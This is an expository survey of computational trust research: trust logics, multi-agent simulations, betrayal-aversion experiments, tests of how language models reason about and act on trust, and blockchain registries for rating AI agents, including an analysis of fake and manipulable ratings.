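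Additional information can cancel a reason for trust or distrust. A customer who receives a defective item may therefore distrust the seller. If the seller then refunds the money, the customer need no longer distrust the seller, but still has no reason to trust it. A running total of ratings would only add the refund as another entry, without cancelling the earlier one.

Aldini and colleagues take the phrase "decision trust" from the definition Jøsang uses, but their formula has no term for a possible loss or an alternative. Trusting a statement here means being willing to accept it as true even though it may be false. A customer that accepts "the translator is good" accepts it whether the job is a leaflet or a contract, unless the designer writes the size of the loss into the reason.

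"Most likely" also behaves differently from a high probability. In SBTrust, if the translator's record supports, for each of 20 pages, the claim that the page is correct, then it also supports the claim that the whole document is correct. With an independent chance of 0.95 for each page, the chance for the whole document is only about 0.36. Aldini and colleagues discuss the similar puzzle of a lottery in which each ticket is likely to lose. The logic does not allow the conclusion that every ticket will lose, because that would lead to a contradiction. It does allow the conclusion about the document, because all 20 pages can be correct.

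A program can check an SBTrust statement against a given model in polynomial time, but deciding whether a statement is true in every model is much harder. Aldini and colleagues acknowledge that their logic's flexibility comes with "reduced deductive power", and they leave a quantitative version with several agents for later. Other work uses different foundations. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) defines trust through what an agent knows and what justifies it. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) adds just one trust operator, by design, to a logic in which a statement is true only if it has a proof.

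### Where the strengths come from

| Method | What it can express | What a program can compute | Source of belief strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy map | Beliefs, their sources and their weights | A trust value for each candidate | Weighted sources, with weights from the designer |
| ForTrust logic of 2008 | Trust now, trust in general, reputation | Inferences from given beliefs | None |
| Jason agent | Graded beliefs about action and power | A ranking of known partners | Answer rates and past quality |
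| BDI+Repage | Image, reputation, desires and plans | A choice of action | Experience and reports, through Repage |
| Huang and colleagues | Changing beliefs about others' minds | Whether a trust statement holds in a restricted model | Prior probabilities and Bayes' rule |
| SBTrust | Trust for any stated reason | Whether a statement holds in a given model | None |

The Jason agent and BDI+Repage address Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's complaint most directly, since each has a procedure for turning recorded events into beliefs the agent can use. BDI+Repage can also learn from what others report. Huang and colleagues have the best-justified rule for revising a belief, but an agent can apply it only if somebody has specified how each kind of trustee tends to behave.

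Experience does not correct a trustor's mistaken assumptions about how careful and careless agents behave. Suppose a trustor gives a translator a 2/3 chance of being careful, and assumes that careful translators deliver on time 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. After five punctual deliveries, it is 99.8% sure that the translator is careful. If careless translators are actually punctual 80% of the time, the correct figure is about 78%. More deliveries reduce the effect of a wrong prior, but this trustor grows more confident with each punctual one because it treats punctuality as stronger evidence of carefulness than it is.

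## Tests of the theory in simulations and with people (from 2004)

The beliefs in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory are worth forming only if they help a trustor choose better than it could from a plain record of successes and failures. From 2004, they and their collaborators tested this by comparing different kinds of trustor in simulated markets. Economists separately asked whether people mind if a risk comes from another person instead of from chance when the odds and payoffs are the same.

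### Choosing a contractor

In a contract net, a protocol from 1980, an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the announcer picks a bidder. Falcone, Giovanni Pezzulo, Castelfranchi and Gianguglielmo Calvi used this protocol to compare ways of trusting. They presented their first results in 2004 and fuller results in a chapter of *Trusting Agents for Trusting Electronic Societies* (Falcone, Barber and colleagues, 2005).

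Each simulation had six agents. Every agent had a random ability for each task and a single random willingness, both between 0 and 1. It worked in random surroundings that could help or hinder it. Willingness set the number of attempts an agent made at a task, from one to ten. Each attempt succeeded with a probability equal to the agent's ability, adjusted for its surroundings. An agent needed three successful attempts to complete a task, or five in a harder version.

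Suppose a translator has an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.3, and ignore the effect of its surroundings. It makes three attempts, and the task needs three successes, so it completes the task with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A translator with an ability of 0.4 and a willingness of 0.9 makes nine attempts and has a slightly better chance, about 0.77. A translator with a willingness of 0.2 makes only two attempts, so it always fails, however able it is. As in the 1998 formula, high ability cannot make up for a lack of willingness.

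The cognitive trustor combined ability, willingness and surroundings in a fuzzy cognitive map. The statistical trustor spent the first half of each run trying out the other agents, then chose the bidder with the best record. Other trustors looked at a single quality or chose at random. These are the average scores in the harder version, over 250 simulations of 100 tasks:

| How the trustor chose | Score |
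|---|---|
| At random | 26.2 |
| Highest ability | 40.6 |
| Highest willingness | 48.0 |
| Best past record | 49.9 |
| Map of ability and willingness | 57.1 |
| Map that also included the surroundings | 61.4 |

The cognitive trustor's advantage was largely built into the simulation. Ability, willingness and surroundings decided whether a task succeeded, and the cognitive trustor could learn the true value of all three because bidders never lied. The statistical trustor had only past successes and failures to learn from. It also averaged these results across tasks and surroundings, although an agent's ability differed from task to task. Falcone and colleagues concede that the result is "quite predictable". The simulation cannot show that the three features matter in a real market, because its designers decided that they would matter in this one.

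In a more informative experiment, the cognitive trustor was given information with errors in it, and still beat the statistical trustor when the error was 40%. It lost its lead only at higher error levels. A rough idea of a partner's qualities can therefore be more useful than a record that pools different jobs. But random errors do less harm than deception. Bidders who want the work have a reason to overstate their skill, and the worst of them may overstate it most. A trustor that believed them would consistently overestimate them, so a record of finished jobs would be a useful check.

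In most of these runs, all bidders charged the same price, so the trustor only had to find the one most likely to succeed. Falcone and colleagues also tried a version in which better agents charged more, with half the price due in advance and half on success. A completed task earned the trustor 100. For example, if a translator charges 80 and succeeds 90% of the time, the trustor gains 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14 on average. With a translator who charges 50 and succeeds 70% of the time, it gains 0.7 × 75 − 25 = 27.5. In the simulation, the trustor that weighed trust against price completed fewer tasks than those that looked for the most trustworthy agent, but it earned more. Always hiring the cheapest agent gave the worst results.

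Another version let trustors withdraw a task once and offer it again if progress reports were poor. Some agents reported more often than others, and trustors that favoured frequent reporters did best. Falcone and colleagues added this "controllability" to the trust value. That worked, but it blurs a distinction in their own theory, because hourly reports make a translator safer to rely on without making it more able or willing to do the task.

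### The painting contest

The people who designed the contract-net world also supported the theory they were testing. The ART testbed, a contest for programs that appraise paintings, was a fairer test because it was in common use in the field and other teams had written the competing agents.

Each agent in the contest has simulated clients who bring it paintings from different eras to appraise. It appraises some eras better than others, so it has to ask other agents for opinions. It can also ask them how expert they are or how they rate a third agent, and any of them may lie. Agents that appraise accurately get more clients in the next round and so earn more money.

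Hübner and colleagues ran the Jason agent described earlier ten times against the four best-placed agents of the 2008 contest, plus one agent that cheated and one that was always honest. On average it finished in the second-placed group. It never asked about reputation, so the result shows that such an agent can compete using only its own experience, but not how much asking others would have helped. Hübner and colleagues add that its performance depended strongly on settings they had not tried to optimise, such as its cut-offs for answer rates and image.

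They then removed parts of the definition of trust to see whether each part was useful. One version of the agent kept the whole definition. The second considered only whether a partner could give a good appraisal, the third considered only whether the partner would act, and the fourth trusted everybody. The four versions competed alongside four honest agents, a cheat and two "lazy" agents, which claimed to be experts but never replied to requests.

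The version that used the whole definition earned the most. From about the eighth round it rarely asked the lazy agents for anything, while the version that considered only power kept asking them as often as it asked the honest ones. The theory predicts this kind of mistake when a trustor judges its partners' competence but not whether they will do the work.

However, the published formulas do not fully explain the difference. A partner that never replies keeps its starting image of exactly 0.5, and the agent required an image *above* 0.5. The version that considered only power should therefore have distrusted the lazy agents too, so some detail of the program may partly explain the result.

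The test also covered less of the theory than it seems to. Capability and intention had already been merged into a single belief about acting, and every version had the same goal, so Hübner and colleagues could remove only two parts. One of these was the belief about replying, which could make a difference only because the lazy agents did not always reply. Every request in the contest was for the same kind of work, so the experiment could not test whether the agent would trust a partner for one task but not for another.

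### Judging a stranger by its category

The Jason agent needed a history with its partners, and the cognitive trustor in the contract net needed someone to describe its potential partners. A trustor meeting a translator for the first time has neither, but it may be able to see what kind of translator it is dealing with. Michael Bacharach and Gambetta had called the hidden qualities that determine how an agent behaves *krypta*, and the visible signs from which a trustor can infer them *manifesta*. Membership of a professional body is one of a translator's manifesta, for example, and a command of legal vocabulary is one of its krypta.

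*From Manifesta to Krypta* (Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, 2013) tested trustors that chose one of 100 simulated doctors in each of 200 rounds. Every doctor belonged to a professional category, such as dentist or surgeon, and a temperament category, such as careful or impulsive. The trustor could see both categories and knew the range of skills that went with each, but could not see an individual doctor's skills. A score of 1 means that the trustor chose the best doctor available. The table shows average scores for a dental operation, first in neutral conditions and then in conditions that could raise or lower a doctor's result by up to 20%.

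| What the trustor used | Neutral conditions | Variable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Past results | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Categories and current conditions | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The trustor that relied on past results tried all 100 doctors once, including the ear specialists and the cancer specialists, before settling on one. Its average during those trials should be about 0.52, as with random choice, and afterwards it chose the best doctor every time. The average of 0.52 and 1 is 0.76, so the initial trials explain its entire shortfall. In a longer run with the same doctors, it would overtake the trustor that used only categories after about 335 rounds. Falcone and colleagues admit that the trustor relying on past results was naive. A more sensible one would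 have stopped searching once it had found a good doctor.

Categories saved time by narrowing the search. A trustor that combined them with past results needed only about 25 rounds to find the best dentist. Categories saved less time when the task did not indicate a specialism. For an infection that no category was designed to treat, random choice scored 0.68, past results 0.84 and categories 0.92. The trustor that used both categories and past results had to try one profession after another for about 75 rounds for this infection.

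More information did not always help. When conditions could change results by no more than 5%, the trustor that used all three sources scored 0.93, while the one that ignored conditions scored 0.97. Falcone and colleagues suggest that the first trustor gave conditions too much weight. The designers had fixed that weight in advance, so the trustor could not reduce it when conditions hardly mattered.

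As in the contract-net simulations, the designers gave the trustor an accurate description of the world. They defined the categories, and no doctor ever displayed a false sign. In a real marketplace, a fake translator can copy a professional body's badge. Copying the badge becomes more profitable as trustors rely on it more, so their reliance may make the sign less useful.

### Strangers who keep arriving

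A fixed population suits a trustor that learns about individuals. In *Reasoning with Categories for Trusting Strangers* (2011), Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues simulated a population of 100 doctors and replaced a given share of them with strangers every five rounds. The task was to treat chickenpox, for which paediatricians were best.

When no doctors were replaced, the best trustor combined categories with memories of individual doctors. When a fifth of the doctors were replaced every five rounds, this trustor scored 0.93, the same as one that used its experience to learn about categories instead. When two-fifths were replaced, the first trustor's score fell to 0.87, while the second's stayed at 0.93. After a doctor leaves, a trustor can no longer use its memories of that doctor, but it can still use what it knows about paediatricians in general. This is the clearest case in these studies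 for reasoning from categories, and it applies to any open system where agents come and go.

Troublingly, the trustor that learned about categories gained part of its advantage by coming to prefer women. Venanzi and colleagues had programmed female doctors to perform 10% better at this task and had not told the trustor, which discovered the difference itself. This preference raised its score by about 10% compared with a trustor that used only professions and temperaments.

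The preference was accurate here because the designers had made it so. In a real record, a similar difference might have arisen because one group had treated harder cases, and the trustor could not tell. It would then pass over good doctors and get little evidence to correct itself. Even a real difference in averages is little help in judging a particular doctor whose own record is available.

### A theory against a learning program

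The simulations so far had compared the theory with methods that used less information. *Facing Openness with Socio Cognitive Trust and Categories*, a companion paper that Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues also published in 2011, made a fairer comparison. It gave the same information about tasks, visible signs and conditions to three trustors, all of which could learn from experience. The first used a fuzzy cognitive map arranged according to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, with separate nodes for ability, willingness and external conditions. The second used a neural network, which had to learn how to combine the inputs. The third used a decision tree to sort past partners into stereotypes, a method based on work by Burnett and colleagues.

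The neural network eventually made the best choices, scoring about 0.95 compared with about 0.85 for the map. But the map learned faster and could predict a doctor's result to within 0.1 after 16 rounds, while the network needed about 32. The stereotypes never became as reliable, and their predictions were often out by nearly 0.2.

These results fit the Bayesian reply to Castelfranchi and Falcone fairly well, since the theory's structure helped only while the trustor had little experience. A trustor that deals with a stranger once a month would take 16 months to go from 16 rounds to 32.

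Venanzi and colleagues also tested how much the map depended on good initial assumptions. With an accurate estimate of how well each category suited the task, it needed only six rounds to learn. They then started it with misleading weights, including 0.17 for paediatricians and 0.63 for surgeons. After about 50 rounds it had corrected these to 0.88 and −0.06, and its predictions were as good as those of the other maps. A map with the theory's structure could therefore correct bad starting values, at least in a simulation whose designers had adopted the same structure.

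### When a person decides the outcome

In all these simulations, a trustor chose the partner with the highest score. None tested Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim that a trustor may accept one partner and reject another, even when both have the same overall chance of success, because its doubts concern the partner's will in one case and the surroundings in the other. Because this claim is about what trustors care about, evidence for it has to come from people.

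In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered students a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. In one version, a draw from an urn settled the gamble. In the trust version, a second student settled it by choosing either $15 for each of them or $22 for the second student and $8 for the first. Another version used the urn but also paid a passive second student the same amounts as in the trust version, in case participants cared about what the other person received.

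Participants stated the lowest chance of receiving $15 at which they would take the gamble. The experimenters then revealed the actual chance, and the gamble went ahead only for those whose minimum was no higher than that. Participants could not improve their odds by overstating their minimum. In the trust version, the actual chance was the share of second students who had chosen the equal split. Nine of 31 had done so, or 29%, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser put 29 white marbles among the 100 in the urn to match.

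Someone who cares only about the average payment should accept any chance above

$$\frac{10 - 8}{15 - 8} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

| What settled the gamble | Mean minimum chance | Median | Participants deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The urn, with nobody else affected | 0.37 | 0.30 | 25 |
| The urn, with a second student also paid | 0.32 | 0.29 | 29 |
| The second student's choice | 0.54 | 0.50 | 31 |

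The two urn versions did not differ significantly, so the second student's payment cannot explain the much higher figure for the trust version. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people who are betrayed suffer a loss beyond the money. If participants otherwise cared only about average payments, a minimum of 0.54 means that they valued the $8 at about $4.10, compared with about $7.60 in the urn version with a passive second student.

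An aversion to betrayal would produce the behaviour Castelfranchi and Falcone describe. Suppose that a half-hearted translator and a badly connected one each succeed 82% of the time. With the payoffs from the first document, delegating to either is worth 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 20 = 4.6, compared with 4 for the trustor's own translation. Now suppose that the trustor counts being let down deliberately as a further loss of 5. If the half-hearted translator fails only through lack of effort, delegating to it is worth 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 25 = 3.7. The trustor therefore rejects it but still accepts the badly connected one, although both are equally likely to succeed.

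A Bayesian can account for this by including the extra loss in the utilities, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser do in their equations. If a software agent's owner feels betrayal, the agent should take the source of the risk into account too, even though it feels no betrayal itself.

The experiment does not closely match the case of the two translators, because it compared a person with an urn rather than with a trustee who might fail through bad luck. A closer test would offer participants two people with the same chance of success, one who might choose to let them down and one who could fail only if something prevented them from helping.

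### Does betrayal explain the difference?

In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. The gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, according to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*.

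The explanation is more open to dispute. Bohnet and Zeckhauser themselves considered that participants might instead dislike giving up control, find it a burden to judge a stranger, or not want to owe money to somebody's kindness. The stated minimums do not distinguish these motives from an aversion to betrayal. To support the betrayal explanation, Bohnet and Zeckhauser cited other experiments, in which employers paid to punish workers who had taken a generous wage and then shirked. People who merely disliked losing control would have no reason to do that.

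General loss aversion is another possible explanation. *What you don't know won't hurt you* describes an experiment that aimed to isolate the effect of betrayal by varying how participants' uncertainty about the other person was resolved. The experiment still found that this effect was substantial.

Other critics question the measure. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people state lower minimums when their prospects are worse, although the minimum should not depend on what they expect to be offered. This could produce a gap even without fear of betrayal. If students expected half their fellow students to share fairly but expected worse odds from the urn, they would state a higher minimum for the students.

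Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and Strategic Ambiguity*, offer the most serious alternative explanation. Many people dislike ambiguous risks, whose probabilities are unknown. They found in an experiment that ambiguity about other people can explain the earlier findings without any aversion to betrayal. They also cite their own previous work, in which people who disliked ambiguity trusted less.

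If they are right, the experiments support a different part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, in which the strength of a belief also reflects how far the trustor relies on it. A trustor might give a stranger and an urn the same chance of success but be much less sure of its estimate for the stranger. It would then treat them differently because it knows less about the stranger, not because it minds who causes a failure. Better evidence about the stranger would remove this difference, but a trustor that feared betrayal would still want better odds from the stranger than from the urn.

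Evans and Krueger's experiments showed that people do not always demand better odds from a person than from chance. The psychologist David Dunning similarly observed, in remarks published by the National Academies, that people can be cynical about others and yet trust them in practice. The findings may conflict because people asked for a minimum probability have to think about being let down, while people facing a direct choice may feel that refusing would insult the other person. The source of the risk affects the decision in both cases, but whether it makes people more or less willing to trust seems to depend on how the experimenter puts the question.

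## Language-model agents and the scores kept about them (2024–2026)

Many of the agents that people now delegate to run on language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The designer of a Jason agent can print out its beliefs and read, for instance, that it puts a translator's chance of answering at 0.95. A language model has no such list, and none of the billions of numbers it contains is labelled as a belief about a translator. To find out whether a model-based agent trusts a translator, and why, a researcher can question it, examine its internal activity, or give it choices that require it to give something up.

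### Asking a model about trust

In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, a pilot study from July 2025, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues put a summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory into the instructions for four language models. The summary explained willingness, competence and safety (the belief that the other person will do no harm), and distinguished trust as a belief from trust as a decision and as an act. The models then read five conversations between a professor and Alex, who hoped to do a PhD with him. In the fourth, Alex had missed a second deadline without asking for help. After each conversation, the models had to state both people's goals, assess the trust between them, and suggest how the trustee could earn more of it.

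The first author wrote model answers for comparison. A response scored 3 if it matched them completely, 2 if it mostly matched, 1 if only a few points did, and 0 if it was entirely wrong. GPT-4o did best overall, although after the first conversation it credited the professor with a piece of advice he had not given. The other three models scored as follows on the missed deadline:

| Model | Goals | Willingness | Competence | Safety | Level of trust |
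|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, the level of trust should follow from the truster's beliefs. Here Llama and Gemma agreed with the author about the level but got willingness mostly wrong, while Mixtral did the reverse. One conversation and one person's answers are weak evidence, but they show that a model can match the author's level of trust while misjudging a belief that should help determine it.

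In the second half of the study, the models played either a supervisor who wants a student to join her or the student who wants to join. As the supervisor, GPT-4o proposed answering the student's email warmly, sending her publications and explaining the funding. These are sensible ways to convince a student that a supervisor is willing, competent and safe, but they work equally well if she is none of these, and an agent selling translations could use the same approach.

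The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer models would not remove the limit in the design, which is that the models were given the theory and commented on trust between people, but never had to rely on anyone themselves.

### Looking for trust inside a model

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (March 2026), the same researchers, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, examined a model's internal activity instead. They used GPT-J-6B, a small and by now very old model, because anyone can inspect that activity layer by layer.

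They had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which Katherine, a software engineer, trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 showing the opposite. GPT-J turns each fragment of a story into a list of 4,096 numbers in each of its 28 layers. Debnath and colleagues averaged these lists over the trusting stories and over the distrusting ones, subtracted one average from the other, and then averaged the differences over the layers:

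$$v_{\text{trust}} = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{l=1}^{28}\left(\bar h_l^{+} - \bar h_l^{-}\right)$$

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. The researchers also computed directions for competence, willingness and other concepts, and compared each with the direction for trust by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They counted a concept as close to trust if the similarity was above 0.6, a level reached by only a fifth of the pairs in a separate set of 60 general concepts.

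The concepts came from five theories, namely Castelfranchi and Falcone's, Marsh's, and three from research on organisations.

| Theory | Concepts | Average similarity | Above 0.6 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 10 | 0.730 | 8 | 80% |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.697 | 7 | 78% |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.670 | 4 | 80% |
| McKnight and colleagues | 6 | 0.664 | 5 | 83% |
| Mayer and colleagues | 9 | 0.453 | 5 | 56% |

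Debnath and colleagues concluded that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, whose listed concepts have the highest average similarity to trust and include the most with a similarity above 0.6. Counting concepts above 0.6 favours theories with long lists, and McKnight's theory has the largest share above that threshold. The average also depends on which concepts are listed, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's list omits risk, although in their theory trust leads to a decision to accept risk. Risk had a similarity of −0.85 to trust, but it lowered the average only for Mayer's theory. Adding it to Castelfranchi and Falcone's list would lower their average to about 0.59 and put their theory fourth.

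The scores for individual concepts support the conclusion better. Confidence (0.92) and reputation (0.90) scored highest on Castelfranchi and Falcone's list, but both also appear in other theories. Of the four concepts that appear only in theirs, willingness, commitment and security scored above 0.8, while fulfilment scored 0.43.

A high similarity shows that stories about a trusted colleague and stories about, say, a competent one change GPT-J's activity in similar ways. This may be partly because both kinds describe an office where people get on. That can't be the whole explanation, since benevolence scored −0.14 even though its stories were about kindness, and the wording of the stories may also matter. Similarity also doesn't show whether or how a model combines competence and willingness. Both could lie close to trust in a model that multiplies them, adds them, or ignores them when it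 delegates. A researcher could test this by changing the model's activity along the competence direction while it chooses a translator, and seeing whether the choice changes. Debnath and colleagues suggest using their directions to steer models towards more trustworthy behaviour, which would require similar experiments.

### Trust games

In the trust game, which economists introduced in 1995, the first player receives some money, often $10, and may send any part of it to the second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) applied the game to language models playing human characters. It measured trust by the amount sent, and also required that the model's stated beliefs, desires and intentions explain that amount.

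*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that people typically send about half their money, and it finds a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. But a small change in a player's estimate of its partner can cause a large drop in the amount sent. Suppose a player cares only about its average payment and expects to get back a share $r$ of the tripled sum. Sending $s$ dollars then returns $3rs$ on average, so the player should send everything if $r$ is above one third and nothing if it is below. A player whose estimate of $r$ falls from 0.35 to 0.32 goes from sending $10 to sending nothing. The newer models may have rated their partners as less trustworthy, or they may have worked out that a selfish partner in a single round keeps everything. The amount sent is a decision, and as with Marsh's situational trust, the amount alone does not show the estimate behind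 it.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) puts a language model in the trustee's role in an economic game and measures how far it reciprocates trust. The paper describes handing a task to an AI agent as voluntarily exposing oneself to risk based on beliefs about the agent, which is close to Castelfranchi and Falcone's view of delegation. However, the study measures a quality of the trustee, not the truster's decision to accept risk.

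*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say about people's behavior in a trust game with how they play it in role. The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2, all now old. They asked each model how attributes such as age, education and openness affect the amount a person sends, then had it play the game as 50 people with different attributes. The typical rank correlation between the stated order and the order in the game ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the question was asked. The models also forecast their own moves in a longer game, and the forecasts were mostly less accurate for later moves.

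But those beliefs were about the sender's character. A closer test of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory would be to ask the model how likely the *receiver* is to pay it back, and then check whether it sends more money when it thinks repayment is more likely.

The money in these games was imaginary. A model that sends $10 does more than state an opinion, because it commits to a move that can go wrong, but it loses nothing if the move fails. When an agent controls a real wallet, the wallet's owner bears any loss, so the agent needs to know the owner's utilities to decide well.

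### From evidence to decision

The best recent test is in Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026). They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or buy a backup. The rules state every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step, taking into account what the model would learn for later decisions. They tested seven models in October 2026.

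They also wrote 36 pairs of cases that differ in the evidence about the partner or in the rules that govern it. The best choice changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in the other five.

| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions right | Pairs with both choices right (of 36) | Needless checks bought (of 32 chances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 35 | 26 |
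| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 29 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 30 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 29 | 14 |

Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but in five of them at least one of its choices was wrong. In one pair, a partner has worked under a default contract and has either passed or failed a quality check. The default contract remains the best choice after a pass, while a contract that rewards performance is worth paying for after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini paid for the performance contract after a pass and for a contract that guaranteed the result after a failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they bought too much in each case.

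Many models also paid for information they could not use. In 61 of the 108 needless checks, no result could have improved a later decision. Yet some models passed up information they would have gained just by doing the task. In one scenario, a team can follow one adviser's route at an expected cost of 1.860, or reserve both advisers' routes for 1.837. Following one shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only that at least one of them was. Over all three rounds, following one adviser costs 8.68 and starting with both costs 9.28. Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of 15 such scenarios, but it bought the same sort of information in all seven comparable cases that offered it as an explicit audit.

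Chu and Huang then tested the decision separately from the estimate. In 24 scenarios, they gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far and asked them only to choose an action. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its earlier mistakes and made three new ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five. A trustor can therefore have the right degree of trust and still choose the wrong action. Each model answered each case only once, so chance may explain some of the changes in both directions. But if bad estimates had been the main problem, the exact probabilities should have removed most of the mistakes without adding so many others.

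These results also bear on whether such agents have beliefs in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense. Their book allows for tacit beliefs, which were hard to find in a ten-line script. A language model is a better candidate because its choices respond to evidence selectively. In one of the pairs, a partner does two unrelated kinds of job, and a failure at one kind should not affect whether the model delegates the other. Five of the seven models were right on this pair and on the other four where the decision should stay the same. They treated trust as specific to a task, at least when the rules told them that the two kinds of job were independent. That may be enough to count as belief for a designer who only needs to predict the agent.

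The rules in these scenarios also gave the models information about how reliable their partners tended to be. An agent that meets a stranger on the internet has to get that information from another source.

### A public registry of ratings

The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard from Google, lets agents advertise their skills and exchange tasks. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, pointed out that A2A assumes the two agents already trust each other. They proposed adding three registries on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers keep jointly and no single party can quietly edit. One would give each agent an identity, another would collect ratings from its clients, and a third would record independent checks of its work. The protection would increase with the value at risk. Ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, but a medical diagnosis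 would need a stronger safeguard, such as having other parties rerun the job with their own money at stake.

A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, let clients score an agent from 0 to 100, but only if the agent had authorised them. The looser version that went live in January 2026 lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator post almost any number, with two labels of their choice for what it measures, such as uptime or revenue. Instead of publishing an official score, the registry computes an average on request, and whoever asks has to choose whose ratings to include. The client, or a scoring service it picks, therefore makes both the estimate and the decision to rely on the agent. This division of labour is reasonable and fits the distinction between estimating and deciding rather well, but it works only if the ratings contain evidence.

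In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that named at least one service.

The ratings mix incompatible scales. Under the label "review", some clients used 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, and one common label on Base holds revenue figures. The registry takes a plain average and hardly limits the numbers clients can submit, so a single rating can badly distort an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Using the median instead would stop this attack.

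Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings also came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nothing in them showed that the client had used the agent. Proofs of payment could come from x402, a protocol that lets agents pay each other as part of an ordinary web request. On Base, only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 requires for payments in USDC, a digital dollar. Even a genuine proof would show only that money changed hands, because a seller could pay itself from a second wallet and then praise its own work.

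Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers got their first funds and flagged those whose money led back to a common source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source is indirect evidence that reviewers are connected, since strangers may have drawn their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which honest customers seldom do. Removing the flagged ratings leaves 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with none.

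Faking a rating costs very little compared with the payments it can influence. On Base, the median agent needed one more top rating to pass an average of 90, which cost about $0.0027. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. A client can absorb a 70-cent loss, but the danger comes when agents carry the same scores from small jobs, such as ordering pizza, into larger ones, such as diagnosis. The designers had planned stronger checks for the larger jobs. According to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), the registry for those checks was not yet meaningfully in use in April, and Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it by mid-May.

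### Refusals, spending limits and contracts

Other proposals deal more directly with the decision to rely on an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* describes a registry in which an agent can record two independent judgements about another: an endorsement, which vouches for it at some level of trust, and a denial, which is a refusal to rely on it at all. For the agent that issued it, a denial overrides any endorsements from others. An agent can therefore accept that a translator has a good reputation and still refuse to use it. This keeps refusals separate from low ratings, which are easy to confuse when trust is a single number, as in Marsh's model. But a denial covers every job, so an agent cannot use one to reject a translator for contracts while still accepting it for leaflets. Most refusals in this field are limited to particular jobs in this way.

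*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) starts from liability. It uses digital credentials that nobody else can forge to tie each agent to a human owner who is accountable for it. The owner can grant the agent limited authority, as when Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. The scheme doesn't use ratings. The cap works like Castelfranchi and Falcone's damage threshold, and it raises the same question of whether the limit applies to each trade or to all of them together. It also limits only losses of the money it covers, so an agent with permission to spend $100 on a translation can still send a client a contract full of errors.

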